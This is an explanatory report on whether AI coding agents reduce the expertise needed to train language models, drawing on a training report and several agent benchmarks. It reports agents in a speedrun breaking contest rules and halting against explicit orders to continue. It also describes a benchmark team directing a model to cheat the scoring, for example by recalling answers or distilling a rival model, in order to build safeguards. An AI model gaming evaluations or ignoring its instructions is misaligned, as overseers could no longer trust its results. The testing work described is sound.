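# Whether AI coding and research assistants lower the skill needed to train capable models

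## The know-how a training run needs

A large language model is a program that predicts text and, after further training, answers questions, writes code or works through problems. To build one, engineers run a training program over trillions of words on many specialised processors (GPUs). This adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Besides GPUs and data, engineers need know-how, the practical skill of getting a training run to work, much of which is never published. People who ask which groups can build these models usually count GPUs and data, and assume that the methods are in the published research.

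AI assistants now do some of this work. An assistant is an AI system that helps with coding or research, anything from a chatbot that answers questions to a system that works alone for days. An agent is an assistant that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next without a person prompting each step. If assistants can supply the know-how, a group with money and GPUs but few experienced engineers could train models that it couldn't train before. Whether they can depends on what the know-how consists of, which is easiest to see by following one project from start to finish.

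### From raw text to a working model

Few companies describe a whole training project in enough detail to follow. One exception is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on a model the company trained from scratch. It is one team's account of its own work, and other teams would make many different choices, but its engineers are unusually frank about what went wrong.

The work starts with data. The team gathered web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, extracted the text, removed spam and duplicates, and settled on a mixture of 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Companies often publish such totals but rarely list their sources, and Microsoft AI withholds its list for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Even with the list, another team would have to decide how much of each source to use and which to drop. For an earlier model,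 the team compared a mixture heavy in science and mathematics with one heavy in code. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text. In models with 23 billion active parameters (the ones that act on any given token), the code-heavy mixture overtook it on the same text about halfway through a run of some 20 trillion tokens. The engineers suspect the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science writing, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. On their account, a small model learned a lot from these sources, while a large one soon had nothing left to learn from them. Someone who had trained only small models would therefore have kept them.

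The team then chooses the shape and size of the network. It trains each candidate design at several increasing sizes and fits a curve to the results for its current design, L = A·C^(−α) + E, where L is the loss (the error in predicting text), C is the compute used in training, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α set the height of the curve and how fast it falls. If a candidate reaches loss L′ with compute C′, its efficiency gain is the compute the current design would need to reach L′, divided by C′. A gain of 1.3 means that the current design would need 30% more compute to do as well. Anyone can copy this method from a published description, but the description usually omits how the team decided to measure compute. One candidate scored 1.03 when the team counted arithmetic operations and 0.82 when it counted time on its own machines, so the team rejected it. Most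 published reports give only the chosen design, which suits that team's chips and software, so a reader with different chips has to guess how close the other candidates came.

Then someone has to write the training program. Microsoft AI wrote its own, including low-level routines for the GPU. One of the hundreds of settings in such a program is the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. Engineers commonly lower it to a hundredth of its peak by the end of a run. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because models that ended that way did better after reinforcement learning, which begins only after pretraining ends. Reports tend to give the number without the reason, but a team with a different design needs the reason to judge whether the number still applies.

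Pretraining, the first and largest stage, ran on 8,192 GPUs that had to stay in sync. The loss spiked several times early on. An engineer who sees this can skip the data that caused it, change a setting, go back to a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) or wait. The team waited, and the loss recovered each time. Using the logs, the team traced the spikes mainly to code data and to moments when too many tokens went to a few of the model's experts, the sub-networks that share its work. A newcomer lacks a way to tell a spike that will pass from one that will ruin the run, and can seldom learn this from papers. Other problems don't cause spikes. Of the 51 hours the run lost to overhead, 18 came from periods when the job kept running but more slowly than it should have.

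A model fresh from pretraining does little besides continue text. Microsoft AI put its model through mid-training, which is further training on selected data, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Early reinforcement-learning runs sometimes collapsed. The team found that reloading a checkpoint from before the collapse often failed, because the instability had entered the parameters many steps before performance dropped. Its engineers took about a million of the model's own successful solutions, trained a mid-trained checkpoint on them (supervised fine-tuning) and restarted reinforcement learning from there. A spread of solutions from late in the run worked better than solutions from the last checkpoint alone, and solutions from very early in the run set the restarted model back. Companies don't often publish their collapsed runs, so repairs like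 this one normally pass between colleagues.

Teams evaluate a model throughout training, but public benchmark scores can mislead them. Researchers post copies of the benchmarks with solutions on GitHub, the copies end up in training data, and scores rise because the model has seen the answers. Microsoft AI noticed that data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, and attributed this to leaked test questions. It built nearly 40 tests of its own and combined their scores using explicit weights, with half of the total weight on coding. Reports usually give the scores but tend to leave out which public benchmarks the team had privately stopped trusting.

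### What people know and cannot say

Some of these omissions are ordinary secrecy and some are oversight. Others may be knowledge that is hard to put into words. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. On his account she relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and she would lose the skill if she turned her full attention to the movements. Recognition works the same way. A medical student can learn every symptom in the textbook and still be unable to recognise a disease until she has practised at the bedside. A teacher can point to examples, but the pupil has to work out for herself what the teacher could not tell her. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell."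 An engineer who glances at a loss curve and sees that something is off has a skill much like the diagnostician's.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that "tacit knowledge" covered several things. His first published paper, in 1974, was about how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, the TEA-laser, and it took him decades to distinguish the kinds of knowledge he had seen there. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he names three. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but only people who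 share the baker's world can judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He adds that all three kinds feel alike to the learner, because the only way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has it. Much of what the laser builders could not get from papers turned out to be merely relational. People learn to train models by working next to people who have done it, so this is weak evidence that the skill cannot be put into words.

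Relational knowledge appears throughout the project described above. The withheld list of datasets is a plain secret, and a learning rate printed without its reason is a case of mismatched salience. Somatic knowledge in the strict sense is rare, at least outside the data centre, where technicians still handle racks and cables. An engineer's ability to spot a bad curve is closest to somatic knowledge, but the fit is awkward because a curve is a row of numbers that a program can read, unlike a cyclist's sense of balance. Collective knowledge appears mostly in judgements of what counts as good. Microsoft AI could publish the weight it puts on coding, but judging whether half is the right weight, or whether to believe a small gain on a test, is closer to the baker's question about the loaf.

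### Work that leaves a record

Laser builders worked by hand, and most of what they did went unrecorded. A training project leaves a record in code, configuration files, logs and messages between engineers, all of which a language model can read. If most of the missing know-how is relational, a model that reads enough of this record should be able to recover it without anyone explaining it.

Evidence that a language model can describe know-how that experts struggle to explain comes from maths tutoring. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which a model read short exchanges where a pupil makes a mistake, along with replies written by novice and expert tutors, and set down the steps that an expert follows. Novices then studied those steps, steps that expert tutors had described in interviews,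 or no guidance, before writing their own replies. After exclusions, 456 people remained across the five groups. The model's steps closed more of the gap between novices and experts than the experts' own account did. The experts' difficulty in explaining themselves fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, but the study adds that a model can do the explaining from their recorded behaviour. The model needed enough of that behaviour to work from, though, and the tutoring data were unusually tidy because each mistake was paired with an expert's answer to it. Nobody has a set of several hundred collapsed training runs, each paired with the right repair.

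*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject by testing an agent that tries to rebuild the code behind machine-learning papers. It sorts the decisions a paper leaves out by what the agent needs, besides the paper itself, to settle them. Relational decisions need the cited papers and their code. Somatic decisions also need the results of the agent's own attempt, including error messages, training logs and scores. Collective decisions also need the code and run results of a wider family of similar papers. On a test set of 40 recent papers, the agent's versions showed an average performance gap of 10.04% against the official code.

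That is a good result, but the names for the types of tacit knowledge overstate it. "Somatic" has come to mean whatever only a test run reveals, though no body is involved. "Collective" means conventions that an agent can infer from many repositories, whereas Collins reserved the word for what nobody yet knows how to make explicit. More importantly, Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that R0 leaves open and R3 settles, which excludes anything R3 also leaves open. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that neighbouring code and run logs recover much of what a paper omits, but it cannot measure how much they miss.

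The know-how for training small models is now about as explicit as it can be, and much of it is already taught as coursework. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has students build a small chatbot through tokenization (cutting text into tokens), pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, with a public codebase by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as background.

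The argument weakens as runs get bigger. The company that pays for a large run owns its records, so an assistant trained on public text has mostly learned public recipes. Companies that both sell assistants and train large models could decide to train their assistants on their own records. But even a complete log leaves out some decisions. When the Microsoft AI engineers let a loss spike pass, they typed nothing, so a log of that hour would include the spike and the recovery but not the fact that anyone had considered stopping the run.

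Practicing at full scale is also difficult. The agent that Li and colleagues built could run its code, read the result and try again. Nobody can do that many times with 8,192 GPUs, and smaller runs, which take less compute, are what misled the team about its science data. The record also goes out of date. Microsoft AI went through five major generations of its design, and new designs kept exposing bottlenecks that the previous one did not have. In one generation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training used fell from 22% to about 16% before the engineers raised it back to 20%. Even an assistant that remembered everything about the previous generation would have started with the wrong fixes.

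### Three ways to stand in for an engineer

An assistant could replace a skilled person at writing code, diagnosing failures, or explaining and choosing among recipes. A recipe is the full set of choices behind a model, including the data, architecture, settings and order of the stages. The assistant might be good at one of these tasks and poor at another because the feedback on each is so different.

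Of the know-how a training run needs, coding is the easiest for AI assistants to supply, because public examples are plentiful and a broken program often crashes. Teams can also build checks for errors that don't cause a crash. Microsoft AI makes its pretraining exactly repeatable, so that two runs with the same configuration on the same hardware produce identical models, and it tests changes to the program against stored reference results. The team did this for its own debugging, but an agent rewriting part of the program could use the same tests to see at once whether it had changed any numbers that should have stayed the same.

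Diagnosing a problem takes more than knowledge, because somebody has to notice it, find the relevant log among thousands of machines, and act while the GPUs sit idle or, worse, keep running. How much of this an assistant can do depends partly on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. A chatbot with no access to the cluster can explain a loss spike to a user who has spotted it and pasted in the right log lines, but that user already has some of the skill needed for diagnosis.

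Feedback is worst for recipes, because a bad recipe produces no error message, only a working model that is somewhat worse than the one a better recipe would have produced. The science-heavy mixture would have kept looking sensible if the team had not done a second large run for comparison. An assistant's fluency is also most likely to mislead when it gives advice on recipes, since it can easily produce a plausible explanation of a setting, while testing that explanation may take weeks of compute.

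None of this establishes how skilled the person using an agent must be. An agent may complete a task when an expert has framed it and can reject its bad answers, yet be of little help to someone who can't tell the bad answers from the good ones. Only trials with such people can measure how much it helps them. The reversal between the two data mixtures is also a reason not to assume that a recipe an agent found on a small model will work on a large one.

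### Capable models and frontier models

How much skill a project needs also depends on how good the model has to be. A capable model is useful and nearly as good as the best models of a year earlier, while a frontier model matches the best that exist now.

A team that wants a capable model can skip most of the stages above by starting from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Microsoft AI compared several of these with its own model before reinforcement learning, using test text it had kept out of its training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, predicted all four kinds of text better than Microsoft's model, though it has 1.4 times as many active parameters. A small team that starts from such a model benefits from its developer's decisions about data, architecture and loss spikes without having to understand them, but it still needs skill in post-training.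 Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Microsoft AI grants that distillation is a faster way to acquire ability, but avoided it because it considers models built that way harder to steer and less robust.

A team training a frontier model can't take the shortcuts of downloading or imitating a better one, because none exists. Microsoft AI did without these shortcuts, but it had its own data centre, an in-house training program and several earlier generations of the design to learn from. Human raters preferred its finished model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred Microsoft's model in 43% and Opus in 52%. The margins were small, averaging 0.07 in each direction on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with an uncertainty of 0.06. Even so,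 a very well-equipped team working without the shortcuts ended up about level with the strong models of the time and slightly behind one of them.

An assistant that has learned the public training recipes can help much more with a capable model than with a frontier one, because the recipes for a capable model are last year's and many of them are published. At the frontier, it would have to choose among options that companies keep secret or that nobody has yet tried at full size. Some of what only a few teams know this year will appear in reports and public code next year, and an assistant can then learn it.

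## Writing the training program and pretraining a small model

Coding should be the easiest part of the know-how for an assistant to supply, and pretraining a small model is a cheap way to test this. A model with a billion parameters trains in hours on a few GPUs, so an agent can write the program, run it, read the score and try again many times without spending much money.

### What the programmer has to decide

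Suppose a programmer has four GPUs for 12 hours and wants to train the model that predicts text best in that time. She has to choose how large to make it. Every parameter is used in the arithmetic for each token, so a model twice the size can train on only about half as much text in the same time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

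If the four GPUs together perform 3 × 10^15 useful operations a second, a figure invented for illustration, they perform about 1.3 × 10^20 in 12 hours. Dividing that total by six times the number of parameters gives the number of tokens the model can be trained on in that time.

| Parameters | Operations per token | Tokens read in 12 hours | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 43 billion | 86 |
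| 1 billion | 6 billion | 22 billion | 22 |
| 2 billion | 12 billion | 11 billion | 5 |

The smallest model trains on the most text but has the least capacity to learn from it, while the largest trains on only about five tokens per parameter. The best size usually lies somewhere between and depends on how fast the program runs. If her code runs at half the speed, every figure in the third column halves, and she should probably shrink the model. Microsoft AI's fitted curve relating loss to total compute assumes that the model size is already well chosen for each amount of compute.

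Speed depends partly on numerical precision, the number of bits the program uses to store each number. The usual formats have 32 bits (FP32), 16 (BF16) or 8 (FP8). Fewer bits make arithmetic faster but cause more rounding. A BF16 parameter near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a correction of 0.000001 leaves it unchanged and the model learns nothing from it. Programmers therefore often keep a second copy of the parameters in FP32 and do most of the arithmetic in the shorter format.

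Parallelism is how the program divides the work between GPUs. The simplest way is to give each GPU a full copy of the model and different text to train on, then average their corrections at every step. When a model is too big for one GPU, the programmer has to split it across several, and a careless split leaves the GPUs waiting for one another.

The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into a correction for each parameter. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales each parameter's correction by that parameter's own recent history. Muon, a newer rule, evens out the correction across a whole matrix of parameters. The learning rate usually rises quickly and then declines slowly. These choices interact, so a new optimizer needs a new learning rate, and a faster number format frees compute for a bigger model.

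### Tests from 2024 and 2025

Early tests covered only parts of this work. MLE-bench (2024) consists of contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor for a dataset. An agent can do well in such a contest without being able to train a language model.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) came closer, and it tested human experts on the same tasks as AI agents. The team, at the research organisation METR, wrote seven research-engineering problems, including writing a faster GPU routine and fine-tuning a small language model. Each expert or agent received a working starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with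 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores. Most agent attempts barely improved on the starting solution, but agents produced attempts more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent. On the GPU routine, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried. Later tests, including the largest, mostly compare agents with a published recipe or record instead of with people working under the same time limit.

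*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested agents on language model training. Its tasks come from NanoGPT, a compact public program for training small GPT-style models, and enthusiasts compete to make that program faster. Agents had to reproduce improvements that people had already made, which takes coding skill and an understanding of the method, but they didn't have to discover that the method works.

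### Karpathy's overnight loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which leaves the discovery to the agent as well. According to Garry's List, a website that covered the release, a person writes a plain-text file that tells the agent how to do the research. The agent edits a single file of about 630 lines of training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again. That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

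Karpathy ran the method on nanochat, his program for building a small chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, a blog post on Karpathy's thread, the agent worked on a 12-layer model and the larger one had 24 layers. The larger model's time to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

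Karpathy has tuned models by hand for well over a decade, so 20 further improvements to his own code are impressive. The gain was still modest by the project's standards. Bansal (2026) notes in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that nanochat's training time on a machine with eight GPUs had already fallen from three hours to two over the previous month. Only about one experiment in 35 yielded a change worth keeping, a rate that is practical when experiments are this small. An expert had also supplied everything around the loop: a working program, a fixed time limit and one metric to improve.

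The loop takes little skill to build. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept Karpathy's setting but changed the agents' goal to reaching a fixed quality with the fewest parameters, the shortest training time, the least memory or one of six other targets. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one A100 GPU. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the best program needed 13.2 million parameters, compared with 50.3 million for the reference program, allowing for slightly lower quality. The team also compared ways of organising the search, including teams of agents, trees of hypotheses and evolving populations of programs. A plain loop that tried one change at a time and kept whatever helped ranked second with both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A student could write such a loop, so someone with access to a strong model would lose little by using it.

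### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch improved a program that few other people were trying to improve in the same way, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun has a public record to beat. The researcher Keller Jordan set up the speedrun as a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as efficiently as possible. In its optimizer track, the rules fix the data and the architecture, and contestants change only the optimizer, the schedule, the initial parameter values and related settings. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. Because luck can affect the result, a record has to hold up over repeated runs.

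Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for automated research, entered two agents in the nanoGPT speedrun in spring 2026. One used GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and the other used Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work that took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

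The agents needed a lot of supervision. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but also when an agent broke the contest rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. In an important early correction, staff told the agents to keep improving on each new record. The instructions already said this, but the agents had thought their job was to beat a mark of 3,500 steps. In its first session, Claude Code stopped for about 22 hours in total. Each time, it decided it had reached a conclusion and waited for directions, despite explicit orders to continue. Codex rarely stopped but sometimes spent hours on the same few settings.

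Most of the useful ideas came from human contestants. Both agents could read the contest's public submissions, and the winning combinations drew heavily on methods posted in the preceding weeks. Claude Code found one of the most valuable, a variant of Muon, only because staff had restarted it and it downloaded the latest submissions again. In one session Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. When people moved the record ahead of the agents, the agents caught up by building on the new human work. The 2,930-step record is good evidence that agents can combine and tune published methods faster than the contestants who published them, but not that they could have reached it without those methods.

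Prime Intellect then tested how far agents could get alone. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, it ran 153 attempts with 18 models, giving each attempt eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. Agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim by then was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, closed 52%. Most of the others closed less than 40%.

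GPT-5.5 appears in both reports, which allows a rough comparison. In the spring, with the public submissions to read, two weeks of work and occasional human help, it reached about 2,950 steps. In August, without any of these, it stopped at 3,234 after about a day. Because the August run was much shorter, the difference is not all due to the internet, but it is large enough to suggest that a good part of the spring result came from the human contestants' work.

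None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models arrived at similar ideas. Prime Intellect attributes the difference between them to how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. The instructions gave a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance, and 62 of about 100 runs measured the variation themselves, most of them near the top of the table. But the ranking is noisy. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and the company launched several runs for most models and continued only the most promising one.

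Other versions of the speedrun have produced weaker results. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress, working for about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs without internet access. That test and the August study used different models, time limits and starting points, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

Anthropic has tracked its own models for longer on a narrower task, making a training program for a small language model run faster on an ordinary processor. It reports that its best model sped the program up about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. This is the clearest trend in the record, but the task only tests whether a model can make a given computation run faster, and the model can check immediately whether it succeeded. The model does not have to decide which model is worth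 training. The size of the speedup also depends on how slow the starting code was.

### Building the whole system from minimal code

All these agents began with a working training program. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides only minimal starter code for six much more demanding tasks, which range from pretraining to operating a cluster. Agents have four to 12 hours for each task and no internet access. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested 11 agents, each combining one of seven models with either Claude Code or Codex. For comparison, it ran software and recipes built by human engineers on the same hardware, which was four GB300 GPUs for most tasks.

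| Task and measure | Human-built reference | Reference score | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Best open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.33 | 13.60 |
| Mid-train a model before a fixed reinforcement-learning stage (accuracy) | PRISM data mixture | 0.175 | 0.319 | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (share of tasks solved) | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.442 |
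| Serve a model with 320 billion parameters (simulated dollars per GPU-hour) | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 | 9.70 | 0.75 |
| Build a harness for coding agents (task score) | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| Run 28 models on a 16-GPU cluster (service score) | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.469 |

The team divides each of an agent's scores by the reference score, inverts the ratio for perplexity, and averages the six ratios. The human reference scores 1, and a failed task counts as zero. For Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the six ratios are about 1.11, 1.82, 0.99, 1.41, 1.07 and 1.11, which average 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Because the ratios have no ceiling, one high ratio can raise the whole average, and without the mid-training task Opus 5.5 would average 1.14.

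**Pretraining.** The agent received the basic nanoGPT code and about eight million web documents, and could choose everything else about the model. The team measured the model's perplexity on documents it had withheld. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The reference was a published recipe from the open OLMo 2 project, run in FP8 with Megatron-LM, a mature program for large-scale training.

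The agents' code was slower than the reference. In 12 hours the reference performed about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, while Opus 5.5's program performed half as many, partly because the agent had to write and test it within the same 12 hours. Opus 5.5 still beat the reference, apparently because it used its computation better. It measured its own speed first, then chose a model with 0.68 billion parameters outside the word tables, compared with 1.07 billion in the reference, and trained it on 21.6 billion tokens. It also used Muon instead of AdamW and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of the run, while the reference did so only at the end. Zhou and colleagues describe these choices only as plausible causes because they did not test each one separately.

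The agents still differed in training speed. GB300 chips are new, and the compiler supplied with the task did not support them. Five agents patched it and kept each GPU at 795 to 923 trillion operations a second. The other five with a valid model ran uncompiled code at 307 to 513 trillion. The five best models received the most compute. GPT-6.1 Sol's model received the most but finished third, probably because the agent used AdamW, kept the learning rate above zero and chose the model's size before measuring anything.

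The human baseline in this comparison is the OLMo recipe, which came from people planning a longer run, so an agent that can tune for this exact 12-hour deadline has an advantage over it. No engineer attempted the task in the same 12 hours, and an expert who did would presumably have adjusted the recipe too. Still, the result establishes that an agent can go from a bare program to a small model that beats a respected published recipe, and can do the sizing arithmetic and compiler work along the way.

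In the mid-training task, the agents had to prepare a Llama model of about one billion parameters for a fixed five-hour stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common method for language models. They could draw on about 700 billion tokens of web text, maths, code and worked reasoning, far more than they could use. The score was the model's average accuracy after that stage on three hidden tests of maths, coding and science. A model that skipped mid-training scored 0.095, and one trained on equal shares of every dataset scored 0.117.

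Opus 5.5 reached 0.319, nearly twice the score of the human-designed mixture. It took 97% of its tokens from worked reasoning and trained the model to finish its reasoning and give answers in the form the grader accepts. The human mixture spent over half its tokens on ordinary web text and code. Most of the gain therefore came from teaching the model how to answer. Every model scored near or below chance on the science test, so the task can't show whether the agent made the model more knowledgeable. Still, knowing how much answer format matters to a small model is a real skill, and Opus 5.5 worked out part of it by testing. Its checks on a development set showed that the model wrote whole programs where the grader required a single function, so it added data to correct this.

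**Reinforcement learning.** The agents had to build a system in which a model with 30 billion parameters issues commands and sees the results over many turns, then learns from whether it solved the task. No agent beat the expert-built reference, but the scores of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5 were statistically indistinguishable from the reference score. Opus 5.5 and the reference model each solved 18 tasks that the other missed. All three agents dealt with the rounding problem described earlier. Opus 5 raised the learning rate until the corrections were large enough to register in BF16, and the other two kept FP32 copies of the parameters.

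The remaining tasks have less to do with training. In the serving task, the agents wrote the software that answers users' requests. Only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than the reference, and six of the 11 agents scored zero. Opus 5.5 led the harness task because it fixed one extra bug. On the cluster task, only Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, beat the reference, and DeepSeek did so narrowly.

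The team repeated only the serving task under other conditions, and the results varied widely. Opus 5.5 beat the reference at three of five reasoning-effort settings, and its income rose with the number of hours it worked before declaring the job finished. When the team required the agents to delegate to copies of themselves, Opus 5.5's income at its second-best setting or below rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. The main results rest on a single run per task, so an index of 1.25 could have been noticeably higher or lower in another run.

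High scores from agents that write their own code can also come from cheating. Zhou and colleagues told a model to carry out planned attacks on the scoring, such as reading the answers from memory or distilling another company's model through its paid interface. Many of these attacks succeeded against a widely used testing framework. They then added safeguards that stopped every attack in their published list, and ran the benchmark with those safeguards.

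### Where weaker models fail

Eight of the 11 agents ran on open-weight models, and these averaged 0.53. Few of their failures were crashes. In pretraining, one DeepSeek agent applied a published rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, but used the wrong parameter count and trained a model with only 0.31 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. A MiniMax agent made a malformed request after 53 minutes, which the harness treated as the end of the session, and the agent never saved a model. In mid-training, three agents produced models that did worse than the original, and four stopped after 1.7 to 4.2 of their 12 hours because they misread the clock, declared the work finished too soon or quit while training was still running. In reinforcement learning, a DeepSeek agent's export program silently dropped some of the parameters it had trained, and two Kimi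 agents restarted training in a way that froze the learning rate.

The harness made a large difference too. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 in Claude Code and 0.37 in Codex, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.61 and 0.22. DeepSeek did better in Codex, where it scored 0.70 and cost $4.36 in total model fees, compared with $425 for Opus 5.5. An inexperienced user would have no obvious way to know which pairing to choose.

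*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a small mistake that spoils all the later work. The system, built at Morgan Stanley, explores a dataset, writes its own scoring code and then runs up to 50 experiments. One task was to train a model of under 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one GPU and minimise its loss in bits per byte. Training programs usually report loss in nats per token, a unit based on natural logarithms. The conversion divides this by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to get bits, then by the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 3 nats with four-byte tokens is 1.08 bits per byte. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments without getting this conversion right, and its scores ranged from zero to infinity. It identified the mistake in its notes only after using up its budget.

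With the same system, Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 bits per byte, Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.869 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.970. GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its experiments to errors, mainly because the programming library PyTorch had changed since the model learned it. The system contributed less to these results than its design suggests. With GPT-5.2, a simple loop like Karpathy's reached 1.020, which matched the worst of five repeats of the full system (0.964 to 1.020). When Hogan and colleagues removed the shared notebook in which the system records lessons from earlier experiments, the result was 0.994, the average of those five repeats, so the notebook may not have helped. Skipping the initial study of the data worsened the result to 1.091.

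A strong model converts the units, keeps track of the time and checks the exported parameters as well as writing the code. Someone using a weaker model has to do those things herself, which takes the experience she hoped to do without.

### What four GPUs for twelve hours cannot show

Zhou and colleagues concede that their tasks are smaller than real AI development and offer them as a proxy for the skills it needs. For pretraining, the proxy leaves out several things that caused Microsoft AI trouble. Four GPUs in one machine are easy to synchronize, and some failures appear only on large clusters. Every agent chose a dense model, in which all the parameters act on every token, so none had to deal with the overloaded experts behind some of Microsoft AI's loss spikes. Opus 5.5's model was trained on 21.6 billion tokens, while the reversal between Microsoft AI's two data mixtures appeared only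 after around ten trillion, more than 400 times as many.

Short runs can also favor choices that are wrong for long ones. Chen and colleagues took six of the programs that agents had found using ten-minute training runs and trained them for an hour beside the reference program. The best stayed ahead for 40 to 50 minutes, well past the ten minutes the agents had tested, but all six were behind by the end of the hour. In the programs the team examined closely, the learning rate had fallen to its minimum or to zero within the first half hour, so the model could learn little from the rest of the text.

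The ideas carried over to a new training length better than the programs did. When the team gave an agent a library of the discoveries and an hour of training per experiment, the agent adapted them into a model that beat the reference, at 0.911 bits per byte against 0.930. But it had to search again at the new length, and each attempt took an hour on one GPU.

Lowering the learning rate to zero, as Opus 5.5 did, has the same limitation, because it suits a model that nobody will train further. Microsoft AI found that a higher final rate helps later reinforcement learning, but an agent scored only on perplexity has no reason to discover this.

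An agent cut off from the internet can still use what its model learned in training. nanoGPT, Megatron-LM and the OLMo recipes are public, and the training data of models that learn from public code probably includes them. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent can rebuild and adapt published methods.

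## Keeping a large training job running

A four-GPU run that lasts 12 hours will almost always finish without a hardware fault, but a two-month run on thousands of GPUs will hit hundreds. An engineer or a program has to find each fault and resume the run. Small experiments give people and agents little practice dealing with these faults.

### How a distributed job fails

A distributed training job splits the arithmetic of one run across many GPUs in many machines. Several times in every training step, the GPUs combine their results in a collective operation, which cannot finish until every GPU in the group has joined. The job therefore runs at the speed of its slowest GPU and stops if one drops out. To recover, the operators find the bad machine, swap in a spare and restart from the last checkpoint.

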